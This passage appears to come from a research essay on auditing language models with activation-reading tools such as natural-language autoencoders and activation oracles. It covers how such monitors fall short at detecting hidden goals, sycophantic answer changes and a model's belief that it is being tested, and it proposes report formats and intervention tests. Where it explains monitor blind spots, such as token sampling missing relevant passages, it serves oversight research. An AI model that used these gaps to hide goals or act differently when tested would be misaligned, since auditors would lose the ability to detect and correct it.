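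Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. The predictors could not run experiments on the target model, since that would have given away the answer, whereas a real auditor could edit the prompt. Nobody knows how well any tool could do, because some effects may be impossible to predict. The causes were also all in the prompt, where a careful reader can find them. Tools that read activations did help in the audits of secret words and hidden objectives, where the important information was in the model's weights and not in the transcript, so it looked out of place when it appeared in an explanation.

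That contrast fits Denamganaï's prediction that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-reading monitor only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. But such questions can still be hard for a verbalizer. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a model changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracles could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning the user had not influenced.

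How much an NLA explanation adds also depends on how well the reader does without it. NLA explanations helped Qwen3-8B identify an essay writer's first language, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the more capable Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the explanations have less to add. An auditor should therefore test a claim that an NLA revealed something hidden against what the best available reader can infer from the transcript alone.

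Better NLAs may not close the gap by themselves. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behavior more accurately. It also describes a role for activation-based methods alongside written reasoning, because they can identify the internal states through which a change in the prompt takes effect. Finding those states requires intervening on the model as well as describing it.

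### What an audit report should state

Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice to confirm explanations by other methods works best for ordinary behavior, where other methods exist. For a hidden goal in a released model, there may be nothing to compare the explanation with. They therefore propose that reports use separate fields for the part of an explanation that identifies a state and the part that describes what the state does. They also propose labeling every untested claim about what a state does as a hypothesis and, in an audit, recording such a claim as a finding only after it passes an intervention test.

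As a simple first test, the auditor can edit a statement in the explanation and check whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the statement, and the report should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the statement would predict. Most specific claims would probably fail the first step, judging by how rarely single edits mattered in the open NLA that Dingeto tested. Passing both steps would still leave some doubt, because steering can confirm that a state affects the model's behavior without confirming that the state is a belief.

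Šekrst and Geld want reports to include the NLA's error rate on checkable claims, and to treat it as the lowest plausible error rate for claims about the model's thinking. Reporting the rate is easy to justify, but treating it as a minimum goes further than the evidence, because claims that are harder to check are not necessarily wrong more often. An auditor would do better to assume the same rate for claims about the model's thinking unless there is a reason to expect a higher or lower one.

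One alarming quotation means little unless readers know how many explanations the auditor read to find it. The ordinary coding transcripts imply a rate of about 0.08 percent of tokens, so someone who reads 10,000 explanations should expect about eight that refer to a test even if nothing unusual is going on. The report should give the number of explanations read, the layer, how the auditor chose the tokens, and the full text of any explanation it quotes.

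An auditor's report should also include controls. For an oracle, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends asking the same question without an activation as a standard check, and using tasks that the oracle can't solve by recovering nearby text. For an NLA, the closest equivalents are its explanations of ordinary transcripts and the conclusions a capable model reaches from reading only the transcript.

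Applied to the results for SWE-bench Verified, such a report might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material | 50 random response tokens per transcript, one layer |
| Criterion | A grader finds a reference to a test in at least one explanation |
| Result | 26 percent of problems |
| Controls | 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts; under 1 percent of claude.ai conversations |
| Supported conclusion | The NLA refers to testing more often here than in ordinary use |
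| Hypothesis | The model believed that it was being tested |
| Still to test | Whether the verbalizer inferred this from the format; whether the state affected the model's work |

If the explanations don't mention a hidden goal, an auditor cannot conclude that the model has none. In the blackmail test, fewer transcripts were flagged from the NLA's explanations than from the model's own written suspicions, partly because 50 random tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. The auditor can accurately report that the explanations did not mention a hidden goal, provided the report also gives the number of tokens and the layer.
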